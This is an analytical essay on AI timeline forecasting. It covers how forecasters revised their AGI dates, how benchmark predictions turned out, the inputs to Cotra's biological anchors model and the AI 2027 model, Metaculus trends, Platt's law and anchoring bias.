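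Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who had offered bets against short timelines earlier in 2022, gave a similar mixture of reasons in *Updating my AI timelines*. Using ChatGPT convinced him that language models were closer to reliable reasoning than he had believed, though he attributed this to his "own prior state of ignorance" rather than to any major new ability. He had underestimated the returns to larger training runs, and a model he built gave a median of 2037, much earlier than his intuition had suggested. Another reason was that he had noticed almost everyone else updating in the same direction. His new median for TAI, which he defined by explosive economic growth, was 2047.

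Both accounts support Epoch AI's explanation, but they are people's own descriptions of why they changed their minds. Samotsvety's track record doesn't settle whether the change was wise, because it is mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. A reader of the forum version (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere's *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, 2023) asked whether the group also made short-term forecasts about AI, which would show how much to trust the long-term ones. Yagudin replied that he had written down some expectations about the next generation of language models but did not intend to share them there.

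### How near-term forecasts turned out

Other groups did make short-term forecasts that people could score. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. The forecasters expected the best system to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, but it scored 50%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, but overestimated progress in recognizing images altered to fool the system.

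The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced a similar surprise on a larger scale. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
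|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they count as fewer than four separate surprises. The participants greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

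People who expected AI to arrive early did better on benchmarks. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, 421 people forecast where various measures would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and the AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

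| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
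| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were roughly right about benchmarks, with errors in both directions, but revenue was nearly twice what they predicted. An outdated starting figure explains part of the gap. But revenue still grew 4.8-fold from a better baseline of about $6.4 billion, while many respondents who explained their forecasts were extrapolating two- or threefold growth. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion, even though she overestimated nearly every benchmark.

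The LEAP panel, which contains many more sceptics, has again underestimated progress. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so the apparent five years' progress in a few weeks came from GPT-5.2 solving five problems when the forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different ones between them.

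In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task an AI system completes at a given success rate. At 80% success the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The question is still open, but the year-end record cannot be lower than that result.

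The panellists have responded modestly to evidence. The institute compared the ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and again nine months later. On Nate Silver's ten-level scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered both times, new panellists can't have caused the change.

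Most of these scores came too late to influence anyone in January 2023, but they suggest that forecasters who shifted their forecasts towards faster progress at that time were not overreacting, at least about what AI systems would soon be able to do. The larger errors since then have mostly been underestimates.

### Which inputs of biological anchors were too slow

The evidence that favoured the inside view also exposed errors in the leading inside-view model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the model's date was about twenty years too late. Probably the main cause was Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress would halve the computing requirement every two to three years. A follow-up on Astral Codex Ten partly excuses this estimate because she used the only study on the subject at the time.

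*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, argues that estimating the computation AGI requires was the hard part of the forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It also argues that Kokotajlo improved the model mainly by replacing the biological anchors with his own figure.

An error in the growth rates affects the date differently from an error in the computation requirement. Cotra's rates add up to about 1.3 doublings of effective computation a year, which closes a gap of 10^9 in 23 years. If the requirement halves every year instead, the total is 1.9 doublings a year, and the same gap closes in 16 years. At the original rates, the requirement would have to start several hundred times smaller to bring the date forward by the same seven years. For the requirement alone to shift the date by twenty years, it would have to be wrong by up to eight orders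 of magnitude, or somewhat fewer once limits on spending and prices slow the growth.

A mistake about the pace of algorithmic progress is therefore the simpler explanation, and researchers can check it against existing systems, whereas they can't check the requirement for AGI until someone builds it. Either error would help explain why well-informed people gave earlier dates than the model while accepting most of its reasoning.

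### Metaculus dates since 2020

The medians of two long-running Metaculus questions about general AI show how a crowd's view has changed. The "weakly general" system in one question has to pass a few specific tests, including a video game and the math section of a college entrance exam. The "first general AI system" in the other also needs robotic skills.

| Date | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
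|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| Late 2020 | 2032 | about 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| April 2022 | 2033 | |
| October 2022 | | 2039 |
| March 2023 | mid-2025 | about 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The early figures for the weaker system come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and from a discussion titled *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). The forecast date fell by 18 years in 2020, rose by 15 over the following year and then fell again. The March 2023 figures come from Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023).

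The fall in April 2022 looks like a response to news, but if forecasters were responding to evidence, their timing was sometimes strange. New Savanna (2022), a blog, reports Scott Alexander's suggestion that three announcements caused the fall: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, which concerned how best to scale up models, data and computation. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* instead put the turning point in December 2021, before all three announcements. The same commenter found it odd that dates had drifted later throughout 2021, when a lot of research was showing that larger models work better.

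Metaculus forecasts have since moved later. On *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was April 2030 when 1,499 people had made forecasts and July 2032 when 1,741 had. A copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows September 2032. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, likewise found in February 2026 that the date had moved two years later within a year. On *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which covers a weaker system, the date moved from December 2026 with 1,554 forecasters to May 2027 with 1,663, and to August 2028 by July 2026.

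### Why revisions should be hard to predict

If someone gives AGI by 2050 a 50% chance and confidently expects to say 60% next year, they should say 60% now. They already know which way the news will push them, so they can act on it without waiting. More precisely, a sound forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is:

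p(today) = expected p(later)

Revisions should average zero. When nearly everyone's dates get earlier year after year, forecasters may be reacting too slowly to evidence that justified a larger change at the start. In *Shortening Timelines*, a forecaster who moved their estimate from the 2040s to the 2030s after ChatGPT's release conceded that one-way revisions suggest the estimates may be biased.

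A run of revisions in one direction is weaker evidence than it looks. On average, a forecaster should expect no change in their forecast, but that allows many small rises and an occasional large fall. Suppose a forecaster at 50% has a five-in-six chance of moving up to 55% next year and a one-in-six chance of dropping to 25%. The average is still 50%, yet with similar odds each year, the forecast rises three years in a row 58% of the time. Different forecasters' revisions also aren't independent tests, since a hundred people who shortened their timelines after trying the same chatbot were all reacting to one event.

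The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2050, not to the median date. A forecaster who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year always expects the same wait, so each year without AGI moves the median date one year later. Under Davidson's calendar-year formula, the median moves two years later, because each year without AGI also lowers the estimated chance of success in later years. This effect may explain some of the delay in Metaculus's median since its earliest point, although a two-year shift within one year probably also required some discouraging news.

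Forecast dates that get earlier while AGI fails to arrive need more explaining, and the dates in the AI Impacts surveys have got earlier in every round after the first. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether such changes are genuine updating or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. The surveys up to 2023 don't fit the habit well. It would keep the forecast wait for AGI constant and push the date later, but the wait shrank from 45 years to 24. The latest wait, 18 years, is within the habitual range. If it stays in that range for a few more rounds, that would favour habit as the explanation.

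Tracking individual forecasters avoids one problem with surveys and crowd forecasts, whose medians can change because different people answered. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) collects repeated forecasts from well-known people in the field. Most shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024. During 2025, nearly all of those who changed their timelines lengthened them, including Kokotajlo, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their timeline shortened it again. The compiler had to treat differing definitions of AGI as equivalent and estimate some of the uncertainty ranges, but the reversals are hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters can only shorten their timelines.

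At least one of the 2025 revisions came with specific reasons. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a lower probability than before that AI will fully automate AI research before 2028, because unusually fast progress had seemed possible and hadn't happened. It also discusses whether that year's steady progress made the trend more trustworthy and so raised the chance of automation by 2033, but concludes that this didn't outweigh the absence of unusually fast progress.

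When forecasters repeatedly shorten their timelines, it shows that they now think their earlier forecasts were too late. It doesn't show that today's forecasts are still too late, because forecasters may have already corrected enough or too much. It also doesn't show whether they were responding to evidence or to other people, since either would make their forecasts move together.

### Whether benchmarks support an AGI date

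Someone can forecast benchmarks well and still have little basis for predicting when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The results of 2025 therefore gave little reason to prefer one group's timelines. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how strongly a high score indicates that AGI is near. In the updating example's terms, a good benchmark result may have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

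Benchmark results are slightly more useful for judging the forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Its superforecasters put advanced AI at 2060 and its experts at 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*. The superforecasters were also more surprised by the benchmark results, which is some reason to discount their later date. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and participants' accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk.

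Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. RE-Bench covers machine-learning research, but its problems are tidy, with quick feedback and few things to do at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Revenue is a useful check because customers pay only for what they find worth having, and it has exceeded even enthusiasts' forecasts. The AI Futures Project now draws on revenue and measures of how much AI speeds up its users' work, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier. But a company can earn a lot from a system that does a few valuable things and is far from general.

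Forecasters seem to recognize the limits of benchmarks when asked directly. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI development, and then how various test results would change their estimates. Both groups agreed that they would learn little from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, partly because many already expected it by 2027. They would give more weight to AI outdoing human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Even then, the median expert would put the chance of the acceleration at only 20.5%, and the median superforecaster at 18%.

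## Personal judgement inside the compute-based models

Compute-based models depend partly on personal judgement, because they need numbers that nobody can look up and the builder has to estimate. If those estimates come from the same intuitions as the builder's own forecast, the model and the forecast will agree even if the intuitions are wrong.

### The inputs Cotra chose

When Cotra circulated her report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she called the estimates "very much in flux" and said many inputs were not pinned down well. According to Epoch AI, for each anchor she took a range for the required computation from biology, adjusted it based on current machine learning and her intuitions, and decided how much weight to give the anchor. She also gave each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress and its own limit on that progress.

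| Anchor, cheapest first | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest improvement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
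| All anchors too low | 10% | | |

Some adjustments rest on evidence. The brain's computation up to age 32 comes to about 10^27 FLOP. That figure would have implied a substantial chance that a system trained with as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, would be transformative. AlphaStar wasn't, so Cotra raised the figure tenfold and gave the anchor little weight. Other adjustments are closer to guesses, such as the assumptions behind the evolution anchor that the average ancestor's nervous system did as much computing as a nematode worm's and that about 10^21 such ancestors were alive at any time.

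The weights affect the median less than one might expect. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor have a combined weight of 30%, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60%. If each anchor were a single number, the median requirement would therefore be the medium-horizon one. Lowering the median to the genome anchor would require moving 20 percentage points of weight to the anchors that need less compute, and raising it to the long-horizon anchor would require moving more than 10 points to those that need more.

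The genome anchor's central estimate is 30 times lower than the medium-horizon one. At Cotra's full pace of growth, covering a factor of 30 takes about four years. It takes longer later on, because the medium-horizon estimate halves every two years only until about 2040, when it reaches its limit of a thousandfold reduction, and spending eventually reaches its ceiling too. Once cheaper hardware is the only thing still improving much, each factor of ten takes about eight years, and a factor of 30 takes twelve. So even a large change in the weights moves the median by something like four to twelve years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that dropping all but the middle anchor barely changes the model's estimates, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out.

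Cotra's choice of growth rates had more influence on the date. She said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her chief source was a study of image-recognition systems, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody can optimise the training of a transformative model before one exists. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

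The study's figure implies an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, and Cotra's about 1.3 times. Later measurements of leading systems put the true figure at about 3 times. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment to the study's figure accounts for roughly three-tenths of the gap between her figure and the later one, and the study accounts for the rest. That counts against the suspicion that she picked the rate to get a respectable date, because the only recent study she knew of would also have made the forecast much too late. Her spending path was equally a matter of judgement. She expected spending to rise rapidly until 2025 and more slowly after that, with a ceiling based on projects such as the Manhattan Project. So far, her spending path has been close to the truth.

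Cotra later wrote that the model's results had been fairly close to her all-things-considered probabilities in 2020. Other ways of thinking about timelines did little to change her view, though her answers varied with the day and with how she framed the question. She may have adopted the model's answer, or she may have been comfortable with inputs that gave an answer she already found plausible.

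### Cotra's revision in 2022

In August 2022 Cotra published new personal probabilities:

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| TAI by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work in machine-learning research would be enough, because AI progress would then accelerate and the rest would soon follow.

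That change affected other inputs. Cotra had expected a transformative model to need the ability to master unfamiliar skills quickly. Training for this seemed to require a lot of compute, since each practice attempt might last as long as a person takes to learn the skill, and this had raised her median for the effective horizon length to several subjective hours. A system that only writes and tests machine-learning code might not need that ability, so she gave more weight to short horizons and added an anchor for just scaling up language models, with a horizon of about one subjective second. Her old short-horizon anchor had averaged 32 seconds, so the new one requires about 1/32 as much compute.

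She had also seen little sign of deep learning reaching its limits, and she now expected commercial success to draw more money into research. One purely factual correction was that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At her growth rates, that error accounts for about two and a half years, or a quarter of the whole revision.

A discovery about training pushed the other way, and it shows Cotra's forecasting model affecting her judgement. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla results showed that developers could get more from a given amount of computation by using smaller models and more data. Cotra's method fixes the size of the AI model by reference to the brain and then calculates how much data a model of that size needs. The new results raised that amount, so training would take more computation. A critic found it absurd that a more efficient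 way to scale could lengthen anybody's timelines. It may well be a flaw in the method, but someone adjusting the forecasting model to match a hunch would be unlikely to arrive at this result.

The new probabilities did not come directly from a calculation. Cotra gave 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, so the chance per year falls by about half after 2026 and then more than doubles after 2030. Readers pointed out this dip and a steep drop from almost 4% a year before 2040 to 1% a year after it. Cotra partly defended the second drop, arguing that spending can't keep growing so fast forever, but agreed that her numbers would probably shift if she reflected more. She attributed most of the revision to thinking and talking with people, and little to events.

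### Platt's law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought no choice of inputs could fix the method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he makes his case through imaginary conversations with past forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the amount of computation the brain uses should indicate how much an artificial design will need. He also expected researchers to find a new approach to AI long before the existing one became affordable on Cotra's schedule.

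He also complained that her dates were too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes that he rarely gives numbers but had accepted a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030. This complaint has held up better than his attack on the method, since no new approach had replaced deep learning by February 2026.

Yudkowsky's essay bears most directly on intuition where it discusses "Platt's law", named after the science-fiction writer Charles Platt, which holds that people always place strong AI about thirty years ahead. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median that she rounded to 2050, thirty years ahead. In the passage that *Bio Anchors* reproduces, an imaginary Open Philanthropy spokesperson protests that the method would also have given about 2050 if someone had used it years earlier. Yudkowsky replies that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological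 estimate of thirty years.

The spokesperson is right that this differs from Platt's law, under which the forecast date gets a year later every year. Applied in 2000, Cotra's method would have given a date of 2050, fifty years away. But that calculation uses anchors and weights she chose in 2020, so it shows that her arithmetic is stable over time and can't show that a forecaster in 2000 would have chosen the same inputs.

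Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had already gathered the evidence needed to test the law. In 2012 they analysed public statements about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the statement. The predictions did cluster, but at a shorter distance than Platt's, and most fell outside that range.

AI Impacts later reanalysed the same collection and found that predictions made before and after 2000 were spread over similar distances into the future, as one would expect if people choose a comfortable wait rather than a date. It also found a mistake in the 2012 paper's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked like everybody else's. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column on how each person arrived at a prediction as a record of who was an expert. In the corrected data, AGI researchers were more optimistic than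 other AI researchers, so how far ahead a prediction falls depends partly on who makes it.

Other forecasts fit Platt's law badly. Moravec's wait was 22 years, Cotra's fell from 30 years to 18 within two years, and the wait in the AI Impacts surveys has shrunk in every round after the first. A habit of saying "thirty years" can't produce that pattern, although a looser habit of naming dates within one's own working life might have affected some of the answers. Cotra's match with the law is therefore only a weak reason for suspicion.

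### Karnofsky's defence of the model as a bound

Karnofsky's answer was that Yudkowsky had attacked assumptions the report doesn't make. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he calls the model "the biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI in the way the model supposes, by one enormous run of trial and error. He uses it to rule out dates that would be surprising, and Karnofsky gives unusually explicit limits for what he could accept from someone else:

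| TAI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

His own estimate for 2060 began with a feeling that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics, he says, that feeling corresponds to a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered the number to 50% because he thought claims about transformative AI carried an extra burden of proof.

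On the log-odds scale, the range from 25% to 75% is 2.2 wide, nearly as wide as the distance between the pooled judgement for 2050 and Davidson's semi-informative priors. The limits do exclude Davidson's results of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Someone who uses biological anchors as Karnofsky does therefore has a reason to be far from the leading outside-view model but no reason to be especially near 2052, and Karnofsky relied on personal judgement for that last step.

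The bound is open to dispute because it depends on researchers overcoming every obstacle other than computation within a few decades. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that the date is not a safe upper limit if ignorance of how to build AI wastes much more computation than the anchors allow for.

Another admirer of the report, in a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, compares it to a climate model and urges everyone to derive their timelines from variations on it, changing inputs where they disagree, instead of averaging its date with dates from other methods. Karnofsky contrasts it with climate models, because they try to include every major factor and biological anchors leaves out several. If many forecasters took the reviewer's advice, their dates would all be attributed to the same model but would differ because of their personal judgements about its inputs.

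A few people did this and got different results. Kokotajlo recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he believed and getting a median of around 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research got 2036. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he tells readers to mostly ignore his anchor weights and look only at the final distribution, because he had adjusted the weights to allow for wars, pandemics and other things the model omits. In his case, the judgement came before the inputs.

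### The AI 2027 timelines model

Newer models don't use the human brain as a reference point, but they still depend on judgement. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published the scenario *AI 2027* and a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One version of the model starts from METR's time horizon and extrapolates its growth to the horizon a superhuman programmer would need. It then accounts for the cost and speed of running such a system and for AI speeding up research along the way.

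Nobody has measured the horizon required, so the forecasters had to choose it. They also had to choose the shape of the growth. In one group of settings that critics examined, the horizon had a 45% chance of growing "superexponentially", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1 months

As n increases, this approaches 10T and never exceeds it. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, wherever it started. Suppose that a superhuman programmer needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Before any other adjustments, the wait is then:

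| Horizon today | Doubling time stays at 4 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 36 months | 24 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 115 months | 38 months |

Starting from a horizon of 15 milliseconds adds more than six years to the forecast with steady doubling but 14 months with accelerating doubling, even though the AI system is about a million times less capable by this measure. A critic ran this comparison on the actual model and argued that the accelerating curve largely determined the answer and current abilities hardly mattered. Lifland, who helped build the model, conceded that this behaviour was probably wrong. He said he would have thought acceleration much less likely if horizons were still that short, so the settings implicitly depended on today's level of ability.

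The pseudonymous physicist titotal published the best-known critique of the model in June 2025, arguing that the accelerating curve had little justification and fit METR's past data poorly. Other critics added that the model counted some evidence twice. The forecasters took the recent faster growth in horizons as a sign that growth was superexponential, but they also included a separate term for AI speeding up research, which could explain the same observation. Lifland argues that the two are distinct because AI assistance makes researchers faster, while longer tasks might become easier to master even if research proceeds at a constant pace.

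Lifland's general defence was that AI forecasts matter, that any forecast covering the important factors needs some intuitive estimates, and that publishing a model at least lets others see those estimates. The objection is that intuitions are only as good as the feedback that trained them, and no one has had feedback on the arrival of AGI. Lifland also guessed that a more rigorous model would have led to similar conclusions about how plausible AGI by 2027 was. He may have been right, but if the authors expected a different model to lead to the same conclusion, then much of their confidence came from something other than the model they published.

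The project's later AI Futures model represents AI's contribution to AI research in more detail, but each forecaster still sets the required horizon. In a 2026 update, Kokotajlo cut his from three years to one. METR has so far measured horizons in hours, so he had no existing test to determine which was correct. The cut removes about 1.6 doublings, and its effect on the date depends on a second judgement, about whether the doubling time shrinks. The date comes about six months earlier if the doubling time stays at four months, but only a little over two months earlier on the accelerating curve above.

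The effect is modest in either case, which partly answers the objection that forecasters can get any date they like by adjusting this input. Moving the date by several years would take a far larger change. The mid-2026 update at least relied partly on evidence outsiders can check, such as AI companies' revenue.

### Telling an informative model from a fitted one

A critic asked Kokotajlo why, if biological anchors can give 2030 as easily as 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition comes first and the inputs are chosen afterwards. He answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. He also acknowledged that people generally tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that intuition is still central to his own models.

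When a model and its builder agree, that is poor evidence of whether the model shaped the builder's judgement or the judgement shaped the model. Cases where a forecaster disagrees with a model and then changes their mind are more informative. Karnofsky says that Cotra's work lengthened his timelines by persuading him that some arguments for early dates were weaker than he had thought. Barnett moved towards the early date that his own model gave, but settled on a date ten years later. The calculation seems to have changed the forecaster's view in both cases, though both accounts rely on the forecasters' own memory of what changed their minds.

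A better test is to see what happens after someone corrects a measurable input. If the model informs the forecaster's judgement, the forecaster's date should move about as much as the model's. If the forecaster fitted the model to a date they already had in mind, other inputs will tend to change at the same time, in the direction that restores that date. Cotra's revision is hard to judge this way because she corrected the price of computation and lowered her bar for transformative AI in the same post. Forecasters could make the test clearer by writing down their inputs before they see the resulting date and then changing them one at a time. Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations independent of AI developers stress-test influential models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes.

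John Crox did something close to this in 2025. He took a version of Cotra's model that Davidson had published in 2023, with an added term for AI improving itself, and put in Epoch AI's newer figures for the growth of computation and algorithmic progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this moved the median from 2043 to 2030. Nobody could have chosen the 2023 inputs to match the opinions of 2025, so it is meaningful that the corrected model gives a date many forecasters now find reasonable. But this is only one case, and the input that depends most on judgement, the computation that transformative AI requires, is still untested.

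## Anchoring and neglect of base rates

Two habits of reasoning that psychologists have studied could bring a forecaster's date close to a model's even if the forecaster hasn't judged the model well. In anchoring, people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, so Cotra's 2052 could have shifted other people's dates towards it. In base-rate neglect, people who know the details of a case give too little weight to how often similar things happen, which would lead them to dismiss a model like Davidson's.

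### Anchoring experiments

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the best-known anchoring experiment. They spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

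Psychologists compare such results by dividing the difference between two groups' estimates by the difference between their anchors. This anchoring index is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if they adopt it. For the wheel it is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, who proposed the index in 1995, found an average of 0.49 across their own questions. A later online experiment, *Fooling with facts* (2019), recorded 13,000 predictions from app users and found an average of 0.61. Its anchors were factual hints, which resemble a published forecast more than the wheel's numbers do.

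Other researchers have repeated some of the classic questions and found a smaller effect. The forum post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* compares the results. In the original study, people given a low anchor put the height of Mount Everest at 8,000 feet, and those given a high anchor put it at 42,550 feet. In the replication, the estimates were 11,800 and 34,500 feet. The gap was about a third smaller but still large.

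Little evidence suggests that skill or awareness protects people from anchoring. In *Fooling with facts*, hints on a prediction app affected users equally whether or not they had predicted well before. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2024 study in which anchoring was robust and warning people about it made no difference. This matters because many AI forecasters have read about anchoring and may think they have corrected for it. These results leave open how much an AI expert would resist an anchor, though, since doing well on a prediction app is not the same as knowing a subject in depth.

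People also have to think about the number for it to anchor them. In the wheel experiment, they compared it with the true value immediately before answering. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reports that claims of anchoring by numbers people notice in passing have not held up. A forecaster who once saw "2052" in a summary may therefore be unaffected, but one who asks "do I expect it earlier or later than Cotra's model does?" is repeating Tversky and Kahneman's procedure.

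### What an anchor of 2052 would do

A simple way to write the effect is

stated date = a × anchor + (1 − a) × own estimate

where "own estimate" is the date the forecaster would have given without the anchor. If two groups would otherwise have given the same estimate, a is equal to the anchoring index. Suppose a forecaster would have said 2080, sees the model's 2052, and has an a of 0.4, roughly the value from the wheel. The stated date is 0.4 × 2052 + 0.6 × 2080, or about 2069. The anchor has moved the forecast eleven years towards the model.

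Since a is between 0 and 1, the stated date always falls between the anchor and the forecaster's own estimate. Anchoring on 2052 can pull a later date towards the model, but it can't by itself produce the medians of 2039 to 2043 in Epoch AI's table. Someone who saw 2052 and still said 2040 must have started from an even earlier date. The formula can be run backwards to find out how early, assuming that everyone anchored on 2052 with an a of 0.4:

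| Forecast | Stated median | Own estimate implied |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2039 | 2030 |
| Samotsvety | 2043 | 2037 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2059 | 2064 |
| Karnofsky | 2060 | 2065 |

The stated medians span 21 years and the implied ones span 35, so anchoring could have made the forecasts look more alike than the forecasters' views were, and made the early forecasts later. The same applies to the probabilities for 2030, where an anchor of 8% would pull a forecast down and so can't explain a pooled judgement of 25%.

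Anchoring is also a weak explanation for why the judgements are so much closer to biological anchors than to semi-informative priors. The pooled judgement for 2050 is higher than both models, so removing the pull of Cotra's 47% would raise it and take it further from Davidson's 11%. The AI Impacts survey's 40% is below Cotra's figure, so anchoring could have pulled it up. But the respondents' own estimate would have been closer to Davidson's model in log-odds only if it was below about 25%, which would require an anchoring index above 0.7, higher than the averages in the experiments above. AI researchers had also given a similar date in 2016, before Cotra's model existed.

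Forecasters can anchor on each other's dates as well as on the model's output. A forecaster whose own estimate is 2055 and who anchors on somebody else's 2030 would say 2045 with the same a. Such anchoring could spread early dates among forecasters, but someone must first arrive at an early date for another reason.

People can also anchor on their own first guess. In studies that Tversky and Kahneman review, people gave ranges they thought had a 98% chance of containing quantities such as a stock index, and the true value fell outside about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. Forecasters who did this with AI would spread their probability too narrowly around a mid-century date. That might partly explain why the pooled judgement reaches 88% by 2100, compared with 78% in Cotra's model. However,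 it would also make the probability for 2030 too low, and the pooled judgement is higher than the model for 2030 as well.

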